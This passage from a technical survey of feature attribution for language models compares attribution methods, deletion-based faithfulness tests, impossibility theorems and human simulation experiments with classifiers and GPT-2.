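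Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that uses the whole order but gives more weight to the top. It averages the overlap *A*_d at every depth *d*, with weights that shrink by a factor *p* at each step:

RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ_d *p*^(*d*−1) *A*_d

With *p* = 0.5 and full overlap assumed beyond the fifth token, the example scores 0.78.

Which result matters depends on what the reader sees. A person shown only the top word gets the same highlight from both methods, so a correlation of 0 would be misleading. Long passages make this problem worse, because most of their tokens have scores near zero and the order among them may be mostly noise. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that squared Pearson correlation was more stable than Spearman's when many attributions were close to zero. Squared Pearson depends on the size of the scores, as cosine similarity does. But cosine similarity can be too sensitive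 to large scores. If both methods give a very large score to one formatting token, the cosine will be high however they score the passage.

### How much methods disagree

Some researchers had judged new methods by how well they agreed with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested that practice in *Order in the Court* on five text classification datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Excluding attention and pairs of closely related methods, the average τ between methods was 0.27 overall. It was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. At 0.11, two methods order about 55% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

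Agreement depended on the model as much as on the methods. DeepLIFT passes the output's difference from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. On film reviews, its attributions had a correlation of 0.87 with those of integrated gradients for the recurrent network, but 0.05 for DistilBERT. Methods that give nearly the same results on a simple function can give very different results on a more complicated one, which may be what happened here.

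Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on a recurrent network that sorted news by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. The sets of words overlapped more. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, while two random selections would share about 25%. Of 25 data scientists, 21 had run into such disagreements in their work. In a separate survey on how to resolve them, 86% of the answers either described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said that the respondent did not know.

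*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from generative models. A Llama model wrote five explanations for each of 10,880 answers. The researchers ranked the five by how closely each drew on the same input tokens as the answer, once using LIME and once using integrated gradients. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures on average, although the paper calls this moderate agreement.

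### Whether disagreement shows error

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be right. For example, ablation and Shapley values score two redundant mentions of "Ankara" differently because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey therefore think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. Neely and colleagues add that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, if two words contradict each other, there may be no fact about which is more important.

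That defence doesn't work for two methods that estimate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues compared two approximations to Shapley values, one based on integrated gradients and one on DeepLIFT, and found an average correlation of only 0.28. If both were approximating the same Shapley values, with the same baseline, at least one was inaccurate.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, built a test that makes attribution errors easier to recognise. They trained two kinds of classifier on strings of 20 punctuation marks or common words with random labels, so no word or position carried real information. Over many strings, the highest-scoring token should therefore fall on each position about equally often. Instead, the methods favoured some positions over others, and the plain gradient on one model strongly favoured the first token. In all six combinations of model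 and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose also had the least even spread across positions. The same pattern held for types of token in four of the six.

An outlying method was therefore more likely to be wrong in this setting. This result depends on the other methods being roughly equal, and on data where they share a bias, the outlier could be the accurate one. Methods can also agree for reasons other than accuracy. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which studies scores for training examples instead of input tokens, found that methods agree mainly with others that work in similar ways. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training objective. If a model was trained this way, agreement between two explanations is weak evidence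 that either is correct.

### Comparing an answer with the model's own explanation

The same measures can compare two vectors from one method. For example, when a language model explains its answer in words, a user may want to know whether the explanation draws on the same parts of the input as the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces a score for this called CC-SHAP.

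The procedure first estimates the Shapley value of each input token *j* for each output token *t*. It applies the L1 normalisation described earlier, so that every output token counts equally, and averages the normalised scores φ̂ⱼᵗ over the *T* tokens of the output:

*c*ⱼ = (1/*T*) Σₜ φ̂ⱼᵗ

This gives one vector for the answer and one for the explanation, and CC-SHAP is their cosine similarity. Suppose three input tokens have normalised scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a one-token answer. For a two-token explanation, their scores are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the first token and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the second, which average to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). CC-SHAP is then 0.78. Averaging can hide strong effects, since a word that supports one part of an explanation and opposes another may have an average score near zero.

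Parcalabescu and Frank applied the score to 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each task. On three of the tasks, average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, so the two vectors were often close to unrelated. Noise may be part of the reason, because the procedure samples only 2*p* + 1 sets of tokens for an input of *p* tokens, and independent errors in two vectors bring their cosine closer to zero. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than their base versions in all nine comparisons on these tasks, while the Falcon models showed no clear pattern.

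A high CC-SHAP score does not show that an explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, because a model could produce its answer and its explanation through different internal processes that happen to depend on the same tokens. The score also doesn't account for what the explanation means. If a model copies "Ankara" from the passage but writes "The passage mentions Ankara, but I answered from memory", its explanation is false, yet the word "Ankara" may contribute heavily to both the answer and the explanation.

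CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so Admoni and colleagues used LIME and integrated gradients instead and covered more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models. The results depended heavily on the attribution method and the similarity measure. On common-sense questions, the larger model's explanations had an average Spearman correlation with its answers of 0.18 using LIME and 0.42 using integrated gradients. Cosine similarity gave the opposite order, with 0.08 for LIME and 0.02 for integrated gradients. Consistency was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

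Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman's correlation because it gives a model's explanations more widely spread scores. With LIME, the worst of five explanations had an average correlation of 0.05 and the best 0.32, while cosine similarity ranged only from 0.077 to 0.087. But noise can produce the same gap, since the correlations of five random orderings of 75 tokens with a fixed order would also differ by about 0.27 from worst to best.

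The researchers then trained models to prefer the explanations with the highest correlation. When they used LIME for both training and testing, this raised the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21 on questions like those in training, but the gains mostly did not carry over to other attribution methods. A model can therefore become more self-consistent as measured by one method but not by another. It is still an open question whether more consistent explanations are more useful to people.

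### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests compare an attribution with the model's behaviour instead of with another attribution. Let *h* be the highlighted tokens, *x*∖*h* the input without them, and *p*(*a* | *x*) the probability of the original answer. The usual formulas, which Kamp and colleagues take from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER, are

comprehensiveness = *p*(*a* | *x*) − *p*(*a* | *x*∖*h*)

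sufficiency = *p*(*a* | *x*) − *p*(*a* | *h*)

Suppose the probability of "Ankara" is 0.90 on the full input, 0.30 without the three highlighted words and 0.75 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop from deleting the highlighted words, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and a higher score is better because it means the model needed them. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those words, 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Despite the name, a lower score is better, because it means the words were nearly enough on their own.

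An accurate highlight can score poorly on comprehensiveness but well on sufficiency. If the passage mentions "Ankara" twice and the highlight marks one mention, removing that mention changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only that mention may preserve the answer, and sufficiency is then also 0, which is its ideal value.

The result depends on how many tokens are highlighted, so researchers often average over many different counts. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) remove tokens one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and average the drop in output after each removal. To measure sufficiency, they remove tokens from the lowest score to the highest, and a small average drop is good.

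They use two simple models to show that these averages measure more than attribution quality. Each model is a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights, which are also the exact attributions, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second.

| Inputs removed | Drop in model 1 | Drop in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
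| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the highest and lowest averages that any order of removal could produce:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest averages are 0.50 and 0.35, so both models get a normalised score of 1. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so the search keeps only the most promising partial orders. In 12 real language models, the correction often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Comparisons between models are therefore suspect without this correction, including claims that a training method makes a model's explanations more faithful.

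### The problem of unnatural inputs

A deletion test runs the model on damaged text, so part of the effect may come from the strangeness of the text, as with ablation scores. For example, a sufficiency test may leave only "Ankara headquarters Turkey", which barely reads as a question. Normalising doesn't remove the problem, since the highest and lowest scores also come from damaged text.

One remedy is to replace tokens with the mask token used in training BERT-type models. Edin and colleagues do this, but GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use its end-of-text token instead. Krishna and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to retrain the model on data with the top features removed. Retraining adapts the model to incomplete inputs, but the result is no longer the model that the attribution was supposed to explain, and users often can't retrain the models they use.

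A third remedy is gentler on the text than removing all of the top tokens. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this introduced a new bias, because methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients kept about 18. Random scores then did better on the soft version of sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better).

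Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the tokens on average:

(1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^α = π

For example, with α = ½, scores of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04 become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the expected share rises from 35% to 53%. Huang and Chan averaged results over many values of π for two generative models on five datasets. On average, all eight attribution methods had better sufficiency than random scores. On comprehensiveness, random scores equalled or beat three of the eight methods in each model, but a different three each time. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings is still unnatural.

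These results complicate one way of evaluating deletion tests. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) rates a test by how often it scores a real attribution above a random one, assuming that the real one is very likely to be more faithful. But a test could also fail to separate the two because the real attribution is no more faithful than the random one.

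Deletion tests can also miss clear biases in attributions. On Kamp and colleagues' strings with random labels, both scores were close to 0 for every method, including the plain gradient, which was strongly biased. The classifiers had learned nothing useful, so their output barely changed no matter which tokens were removed.

Even when deletion has a clear effect, a test that removes tokens may give methods higher scores for working like ablation, because the test itself resembles ablation. Edin and colleagues relay this criticism. The search they use to find the highest possible score is also an attribution method, and by definition no other method can beat a perfect version of it on this test.

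### Why a good deletion score doesn't guarantee prediction

In a deletion test, a program removes the highlighted tokens, runs the model again and records the new probability. A high score shows that those tokens affected the answer to this input under this kind of removal. The test doesn't measure whether a person who sees only the highlights could predict the result of the second run, because nobody has to make a prediction.

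Suppose removing "Ankara" lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.30. One model might show this drop because it copies any city that the passage gives as the headquarters. Another might follow the passage only when it names a well-known capital, and otherwise answer "Newport". Both could produce the same highlight and the same comprehensiveness score. If an experimenter replaces "Ankara" with "Calgary", the first model will answer "Calgary" and the second "Newport". A simulator can't tell from the highlight which answer a model will give, because deleting a word doesn't show how the model would respond to a different word in its place.

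An attribution's usefulness also depends on the reader's abilities. The one or two leftover words in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* were highly sufficient by construction, but people could make little use of them.

Deletion scores and simulatability can also rank explanations differently. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared highlights of single tokens with explanations that score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and the related phrase in the evidence. Each type of explanation had the same number of tokens. Single-token highlights had the best comprehensiveness, but phrase pairs were the most useful to a program trained to predict the model's output.

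## Mathematical limits on what attributions can reveal

In the Calgary example, two models shared a highlight but responded differently to a new word. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include Shapley values and integrated gradients. For some questions about how a model's output changes with its input, a reader who relies on these methods' scores can do no better than guessing.

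A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two simpler models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.

### Two models with the same score

The proof rests on pairs of models that have the same attribution at one input and behave in opposite ways nearby. Here is such a pair, with a single numerical input and straight lines between the listed points:

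| Input | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (the input to explain) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. But when the input increases from 2 to 2.5, the first model's output rises to 1.5 and the second's falls to 0.5. Knowing the original output as well doesn't help predict these changes, since it is also 1 for both models.

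Some methods use the average output over several baseline inputs. For the two models to get the same score, their averages must match, which is possible as long as some of the baselines lie outside the region the reader is asking about. If the baseline is 0 half of the time and 2.5 the other half, the rising model's average output is 0.75 and the falling model's is 0.25. Raising the falling model's output at 0 from 0 to 1 brings its average to 0.75. Both models then get a score of 0.25, and their behaviour around 2 hasn't changed.

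The construction extends to many inputs by giving each input its own function and summing the functions. Shapley values and integrated gradients then give each input a score that depends only on that input's function.

These steps explain the theorem's assumptions. The inputs must vary continuously, the baseline must have some probability of falling outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions like the two above. Neural networks easily satisfy the last condition.

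### Why the reader can only guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. In the example, the reader must decide whether the output will rise or fall, and may use any rule that turns scores into an answer. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "rise" among all models whose output rises. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "fall" among all models whose output falls. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rise" with probability *q* has sensitivity *q* and specificity 1 − *q*, which add up to 1.

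Now take any rule that does use the scores, and let *q* be its probability of answering "rise" when the score is 1. It has the same probability for both models, because their scores are the same. Its sensitivity is therefore at most *q*, because of the rising model, and its specificity is at most 1 − *q*, because of the falling model. Hence

sensitivity + specificity ≤ *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

Both quantities describe the worst case. A rule could give the right answer for 95% of the models that people train and still fail this test, so the theorem doesn't establish how well attributions work on a typical network. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, where inferences from Shapley values and integrated gradients were often about as accurate as random guessing. This makes it less likely that the problem arises only for contrived functions.

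### Which predictions are affected

The theorem is most directly relevant to counterfactual simulation when the simulator must predict the effect of a change from the scores and the original output. Changes to text are discrete, since there is no input between "Ankara" and "Calgary". But integrated gradients treat embeddings as continuous, so the theorem can apply to changes in embedding space.

Ablation, Shapley values and LIME compute their scores from the model's outputs on the original text and on versions with tokens missing. Two models that give the same outputs on all these texts get the same scores, even if they respond differently to a text that contains "Calgary". The scores alone therefore don't constrain the effect of substituting a new word, though they do constrain the effects of deletion.

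Forward simulation on the explained input, by contrast, has a form of label leakage, because a reader who knows the output at the baseline can add the attribution scores to it and recover the model's output exactly.

### What the reader already knows

Someone who knew that the model in the example was linear could work out the whole function from one score. A score of 1 over a distance of 2 means a slope of ½, so the output at 2.5 must be 1.25. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) includes such prior knowledge in its definition of an informative explanation. The definition starts with the class of functions that the reader considers possible. Learning the model's output at one input rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation counts as informative if there is some chance that learning it reduces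 the number of patterns of predictions that the remaining functions allow on a random sample of other inputs.

By this definition, Shapley values are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite sample of inputs using regions so small that they don't affect the Shapley values at the explained input. A depth limit caps the number of regions, so the tree can't do this once the sample is large enough.

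Gradients follow a similar pattern. Limiting how steep the function can be is not enough, because tiny ripples can still give it almost any slope at a given point. Gradients become informative when the slope also can't change too quickly. If it changes by at most β per unit of input, then

|*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*) − *f*′(*x*)δ| ≤ βδ²/2

Suppose the output and the slope are both 1 at an input of 2. The gradient predicts an output of 1.5 at an input of 2.5. If β is 1, the true value lies within 0.125 of that prediction. If β is 16, the true value could be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5, so the output could rise or fall.

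The gradient's possible error shrinks with the square of the change in the input, so gradients are reliable for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient succeeds for such changes even though complete and linear methods can fail. In the paired example, the gradient is 1 for one model and −1 for the other, which distinguishes them. But replacing a word moves the embedding by a fixed distance, which may be too far for the gradient to predict the effect well.

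Seeing more explanations doesn't necessarily help. Günther and colleagues show that when a single gradient or set of Shapley values is uninformative for one of these rich classes, any finite number of them is too. But under their definition, an explanation is informative only if it lets a reader rule something out with certainty, so the result doesn't rule out designs like Hase and Bansal's, in which people study 16 explained examples before making predictions. Someone who sees a model copy several false cities may reasonably expect it to copy "Calgary", even though a model that makes an exception for Calgary is logically possible. Günther and colleagues' results cover only tabular data, and they leave text, language models and this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work.

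Their positive results are also modest. They count an explanation as informative even if it narrows the possible predictions only in a tiny region around the explained input, so they consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Explanations that have to stay stable

Other theorems show that accuracy can conflict with stability. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no single attribution method can, in general, tell people how to change a decision and also avoid sudden jumps between similar inputs. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a value of at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their value by up to 1. Someone at 0.1 must move up and someone at −0.1 must move down, so a helpful attribution has to switch sign between them. If it changes gradually,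 it passes through zero, where it gives an applicant no direction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns models that developers retrain. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good versions of a model may rely on different ones. A ranking of the inputs by importance must then change between versions or be wrong for at least one of them. Declaring a tie avoids this but leaves the two inputs unranked. A simulator that has learned a model's behavior from its attributions may therefore have to relearn it after retraining.

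### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. By a standard statistical bound, about 185 runs are enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of changed inputs on which the output rises. Finding out what happens with "Calgary" takes one run. In simulation experiments, the simulator isn't allowed to run the model on the changed inputs because that would make the task trivial, but a user with access to the model can.

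Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of runs that ablation takes on long inputs. Their algorithm measures how the output responds to random combinations of small changes and uses those measurements to estimate all the deletion effects at once. For an error proportional to ε, the number of runs grows as

√log(1/ε) / ε

and doesn't depend on the length of the input. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The method needs the model's internals, and each run costs more than an ordinary one.

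The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires higher-order effects, including those of interactions between passages, to shrink quickly. This again amounts to assuming the model is simple enough around the input. In a trial with a small Llama model and 12 passages, one of which contained the answer, the estimated effects shrank over the four orders measured. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that, with so few passages, it may be faster to delete each one in turn.

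### Methods as local approximations

A few months before the impossibility result, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, had given a more constructive account of what attributions can do. They showed that eight common methods all fit a linear formula *g* to the model *f* over some set of altered inputs:

*g** = argmin over *g* of the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ)

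Here *x*₀ is the original input, ξ is a random alteration and ℓ measures the mismatch between the formula and the model. The methods differ in the alterations they consider, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in what the formula must match.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The line from the baseline to the input | Slopes |
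| Ablation | Versions with one feature missing | Outputs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Versions with various features missing, weighted differently by each method | Outputs |

On this account, a method can be useful for questions about its own neighbourhood but unreliable elsewhere. Han and colleagues prove that unless the model is as simple as the formula, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other neighbourhood.

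They illustrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When they replaced features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation and integrated gradients were best at identifying the unimportant ones. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

This is good advice for predicting the effect of deleting text, and it is consistent with the impossibility theorem. It offers little help with substitutions. Han and colleagues point out that none of the eight methods makes general changes to discrete inputs, such as swapping one word for another, and they suggest designing new methods that do. The effect of the "Calgary" substitution is therefore outside the neighbourhood of every method in the table.

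The best linear formula may fit badly even within the neighbourhood it describes. For both models in the paired example, integrated gradients are equivalent to a constant slope of ½ between 0 and 2. The rising model's actual slope is ⅓ for three quarters of that distance and 1 for the rest, so the mean squared error in the slope is 0.083. The falling model's slope is 1 and then −1, in the same proportions, so its error is 0.75. Reporting this error along with the score would have distinguished the two models, although one could build another pair with the same score and the same error.

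Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fit additive formulas badly because of how attention works. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) considers a text that repeats one word. An additive formula's output changes by the same amount with every repetition. But attention weights add up to 1, so an attention head that averages identical words gets the same result for two copies as for one. The proof leaves out information about word positions. Ordinary BERT and GPT-2 models, which receive that information, still gave nearly constant outputs for repetitions of "perfect" after training on data that followed an additive rule. The theorem rules out an additive formula that is exact for every text, but a formula could still be roughly right for small changes to a single text.

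Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM, gives each token *t* two scores, a value *v* and an importance *s*. The predicted output is a weighted average of the values:

*F* = Σᵢ e^*s*(*t*ᵢ) *v*(*t*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^*s*(*t*ⱼ)

Suppose "excellent" has a value of 3 and a weight e^*s* of 4, while "film" has a value of 0 and a weight of 1. The output for "excellent excellent film" is then 24/9, or 2.67. Deleting one "excellent" lowers the output only to 2.4, but deleting both lowers it to 0. The second score lets SLALOM represent redundant words, which a single additive score per token can't do.

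When up to ten random tokens were removed from text classifiers' inputs in tests, SLALOM predicted the outputs with as much as 70% less squared error than the next best method. But when Leemann and colleagues used a single ranking derived from SLALOM to choose which words to delete from film reviews, the ranking only tied with Shapley values on average.

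## Experiments in which people predict the model

Theorems about worst cases don't show how much attributions help people in practice. Experiments can test this by having people predict a model's output. The main ones date from 2020 to 2022 and use small neural classifiers, a linear classifier, BERT and GPT-2, all far weaker than current language models.

### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal used two classifiers. One was a recurrent network that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81% of the time. The other used a table of facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. Participants received one of five kinds of explanation:

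- LIME listed five features with their numerical weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely to stay the same.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that flips the prediction.
- Prototype showed the most similar example that the model had learned, along with up to six ablation scores. It needs a classifier built for the purpose, so these participants were predicting a slightly different model.
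- Composite combined the other four.

Only LIME is an attribution method in the usual sense.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three and tested ten of the others again with new data and a new method. The resulting 39 tests produced 2,166 predictions, 1,103 in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation.

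In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions. They had to predict the model's output on an edited version of each input. They then repeated the task while also seeing explanations of the original predictions. For the reviews, a program made the edits by replacing a few words with similar ones. Half of the edits changed the model's prediction, so someone who always answered "no change" would score 50%.

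The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they received explanations. The number after ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of results group the predictions by type of data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
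| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on income records and Prototype in counterfactual simulation. Both results are tentative, because about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance even if none of the explanations had any effect. For the reviews, which are closer to what a language model handles, LIME's interval runs from −8.6 to 10.6 points, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit, harm or no effect.

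Two test items suggest when an attribution helps. In one, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model called positive. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given those two words positive weights that outweighed the negative weight of "sucks", which suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Participants with LIME or Prototype explanations gave five correct answers out of six, up from three.

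The other review began "A bittersweet film" and praised it as "rich with human events". The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction flipped to negative. LIME had listed all three original words with weights below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91 in the formula, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that changing them made no difference. LIME only removes words, so its weights don't measure the effect of substituting "devoid". After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants got 7 of 13 answers right.

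Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system made its prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for income records. If people could tell which explanations were useful, they should have predicted better after seeing the ones they rated highly. Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for income records. These intervals include zero, but they don't rule out a meaningful link, since a difference of 5 percentage points per rating step would mean about 20 points higher accuracy for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2.

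### Editing reviews to change the output

A person may learn something useful about a model without being able to predict its output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to change a classifier's output as well as guess it. The classifiers labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants would have few firm ideas of their own about the right answer. A linear model reached 88% accuracy and BERT reached 90%.

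Each participant read a review, guessed the model's output, and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident. The screen showed the new prediction and confidence after each edit. Edits had to preserve the guest's experience of the hotel. For instance, participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not invent unfriendly staff.

Each participant saw 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. Explanations appeared only in practice, and only after the participant had guessed. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned, so Arora and colleagues inserted a test review after every two practice reviews. The 173 crowdworkers, about 25 in each group, made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output on about 225 texts.

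None of the explanations clearly improved the guesses. For the linear model, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with them. This model adds up one weighted term per word, and the highlights showed the weights, so someone who could remember them all and do the sums could predict its output exactly. But people probably struggled to remember and combine so many numbers. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could predict a linear model of property prices with two features but not one with eight.

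The results for editing were more varied. For BERT, Arora and colleagues tested LIME, integrated gradients and two explanations based on a linear model trained to reproduce BERT's predictions on 13,700 additional reviews. The linear model's predictions matched BERT's on 88% of those reviews. One group of participants saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and another saw the same highlights plus a global list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class.

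| Explanation during practice (BERT) | Correct guesses | Test predictions flipped | Fall in confidence at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Highlights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same highlights and a word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

The word list and highlights together raised the share of flipped predictions by an estimated 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6), after adjustment for differences between sets of test reviews. The copy's highlights alone raised it by 7.3 points, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. Integrated gradients raised the share by 8.8 points during practice, but the advantage almost disappeared once the highlights were removed. LIME didn't help in either phase.

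Similarly, the linear model's highlights raised the share of flipped predictions from 8.2% to 36.7% in practice, but only from 15% to 16% in the test. Participants who had practised with highlights still lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more in the test. Arora and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but the interval they report, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

Participants did use the highlights. For roughly half of the reviews, the first word they deleted or replaced was in the top fifth by score. The trouble may be that local highlights mark only words already in the review. They don't show what to write instead, and the next review will contain different words. A global list can help with any review and includes words a participant could add. About 18% of the insertions in the test phase contained a word from the list. The list may also have been easier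 to remember than a series of highlights because it stayed the same throughout practice.

The group with the word list was the best at changing BERT's output, but it guessed the output no better than people without explanations. People can lower the model's confidence using only a few words whose direction of influence they know, but to guess the output they have to weigh every influential word in the review. They can therefore have partial knowledge of a model that is useful in practice but doesn't show up in simulation accuracy.

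### Predicting GPT-2's choice of word

Of these experiments, only Yin and Neubig's used a model that generates text. Participants saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and chose the one they thought GPT-2 had preferred. The 20 word pairs included "actor" and "actress", and "wine" and "grape". Ten graduate students in machine learning each judged ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, making 4,000 predictions in total. For each pair, the participant had either no explanation or one of four types, chosen at random.

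| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Ablation | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive ablation | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrastive attributions suit this task well, because they discount words that favour both options equally.

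Yin and Neubig estimated that the contrast added only 1.5 points to accuracy (p = 0.050), using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and word pairs. A plain comparison of the roughly 1,600 contrastive and 1,600 ordinary predictions would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the effect. It is also unclear which sentences produced the benefit. In the raw averages it came from sentences that GPT-2 got wrong, but in the statistical model it appeared only in sentences that GPT-2 got right.

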